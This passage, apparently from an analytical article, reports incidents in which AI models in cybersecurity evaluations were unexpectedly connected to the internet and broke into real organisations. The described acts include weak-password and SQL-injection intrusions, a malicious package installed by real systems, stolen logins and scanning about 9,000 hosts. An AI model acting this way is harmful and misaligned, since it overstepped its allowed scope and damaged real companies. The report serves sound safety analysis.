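Anthropic disclosed three such incidents on 30 July. They happened during exercises in which Claude models had to break into a fictional target and find a hidden piece of information. According to their instructions, the models were in a simulation without internet access, but a setup mistake had left them connected. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes how the models got into the systems of three organisations, mostly by basic means such as weak passwords and pages that did not require a login.

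In one incident, the fictional company had the same name as a real one. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked the real company in four runs and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data. In another incident, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that 15 real systems installed. It then used stolen login details to get into a security company.

The third incident is the most similar to the attacks in Japan. An experimental model could not reach its intended target, so it scanned about 9,000 others on the internet and broke into one company's application, partly by SQL injection. Nobody had told it to look for an easy victim or explained how to find one. It stopped when it identified the company as real, but a criminal's agent would have no reason to stop then.

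Anthropic later found a fourth incident, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. According to Anthropic, each of the four involved a single copy of the model working without other agents, for about 10 to 34 hours per run. Few beginners would keep trying to break into a frustrating target for that long. Meta and Google have also confirmed that their models entered real companies' systems during tests, as CNN reported in August and The Indian Express in September.

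A model can therefore breach a company without a skilled person directing each step. This makes it more plausible that the AI did all of the skilled work in the South Korean attacks, as Meyers said, but it doesn't show that the attacker was a beginner.

We also can't tell from the accidents how often such attacks succeed. Anthropic initially reviewed 141,006 test runs in which Claude could have reached the internet, and found that six had led to a break-in. Dividing six by 141,006 would give a meaninglessly low success rate, because most of those runs gave Claude no reason to attack anything outside the exercise. The right denominator would be the number of real companies the models seriously tried to break into.

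UK AISI's *Incident Report* describes a similar accident in late July, when AI agents took action against real people and organisations during tests in which they had internet access and some safety filters were switched off. The programmer Willison (2026) quotes the institute's technical paper, which reports 19 instances of unsanctioned action across 122 attempts. None of the attacks succeeded. Anthropic identifies the model under test as Claude Mythos 5, which had broken into a real company in Anthropic's own tests, so even a very capable agent does not break into every target.

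The models in these accidents also had advantages that the autumn attackers probably lacked. They were among the strongest available, and they ran without the filters that normally block such requests. Security specialists had designed the exercises and given the models suitable tools. ARTEX gives beginners some of the same help, because its developer had already written the instructions and connected the tools. But the user in South Korea mostly used a weaker model.

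Against a poorly defended company, a weaker model may be enough. The Claude models used mostly basic techniques, and neither of the two organisations Anthropic managed to contact had noticed the intrusion. Older hacking software might have found some of the same weak passwords and open pages, so we can't tell from these accidents how much AI added. But someone would have had to choose that software, run it and interpret the results, and in these tests the models did all of that themselves.
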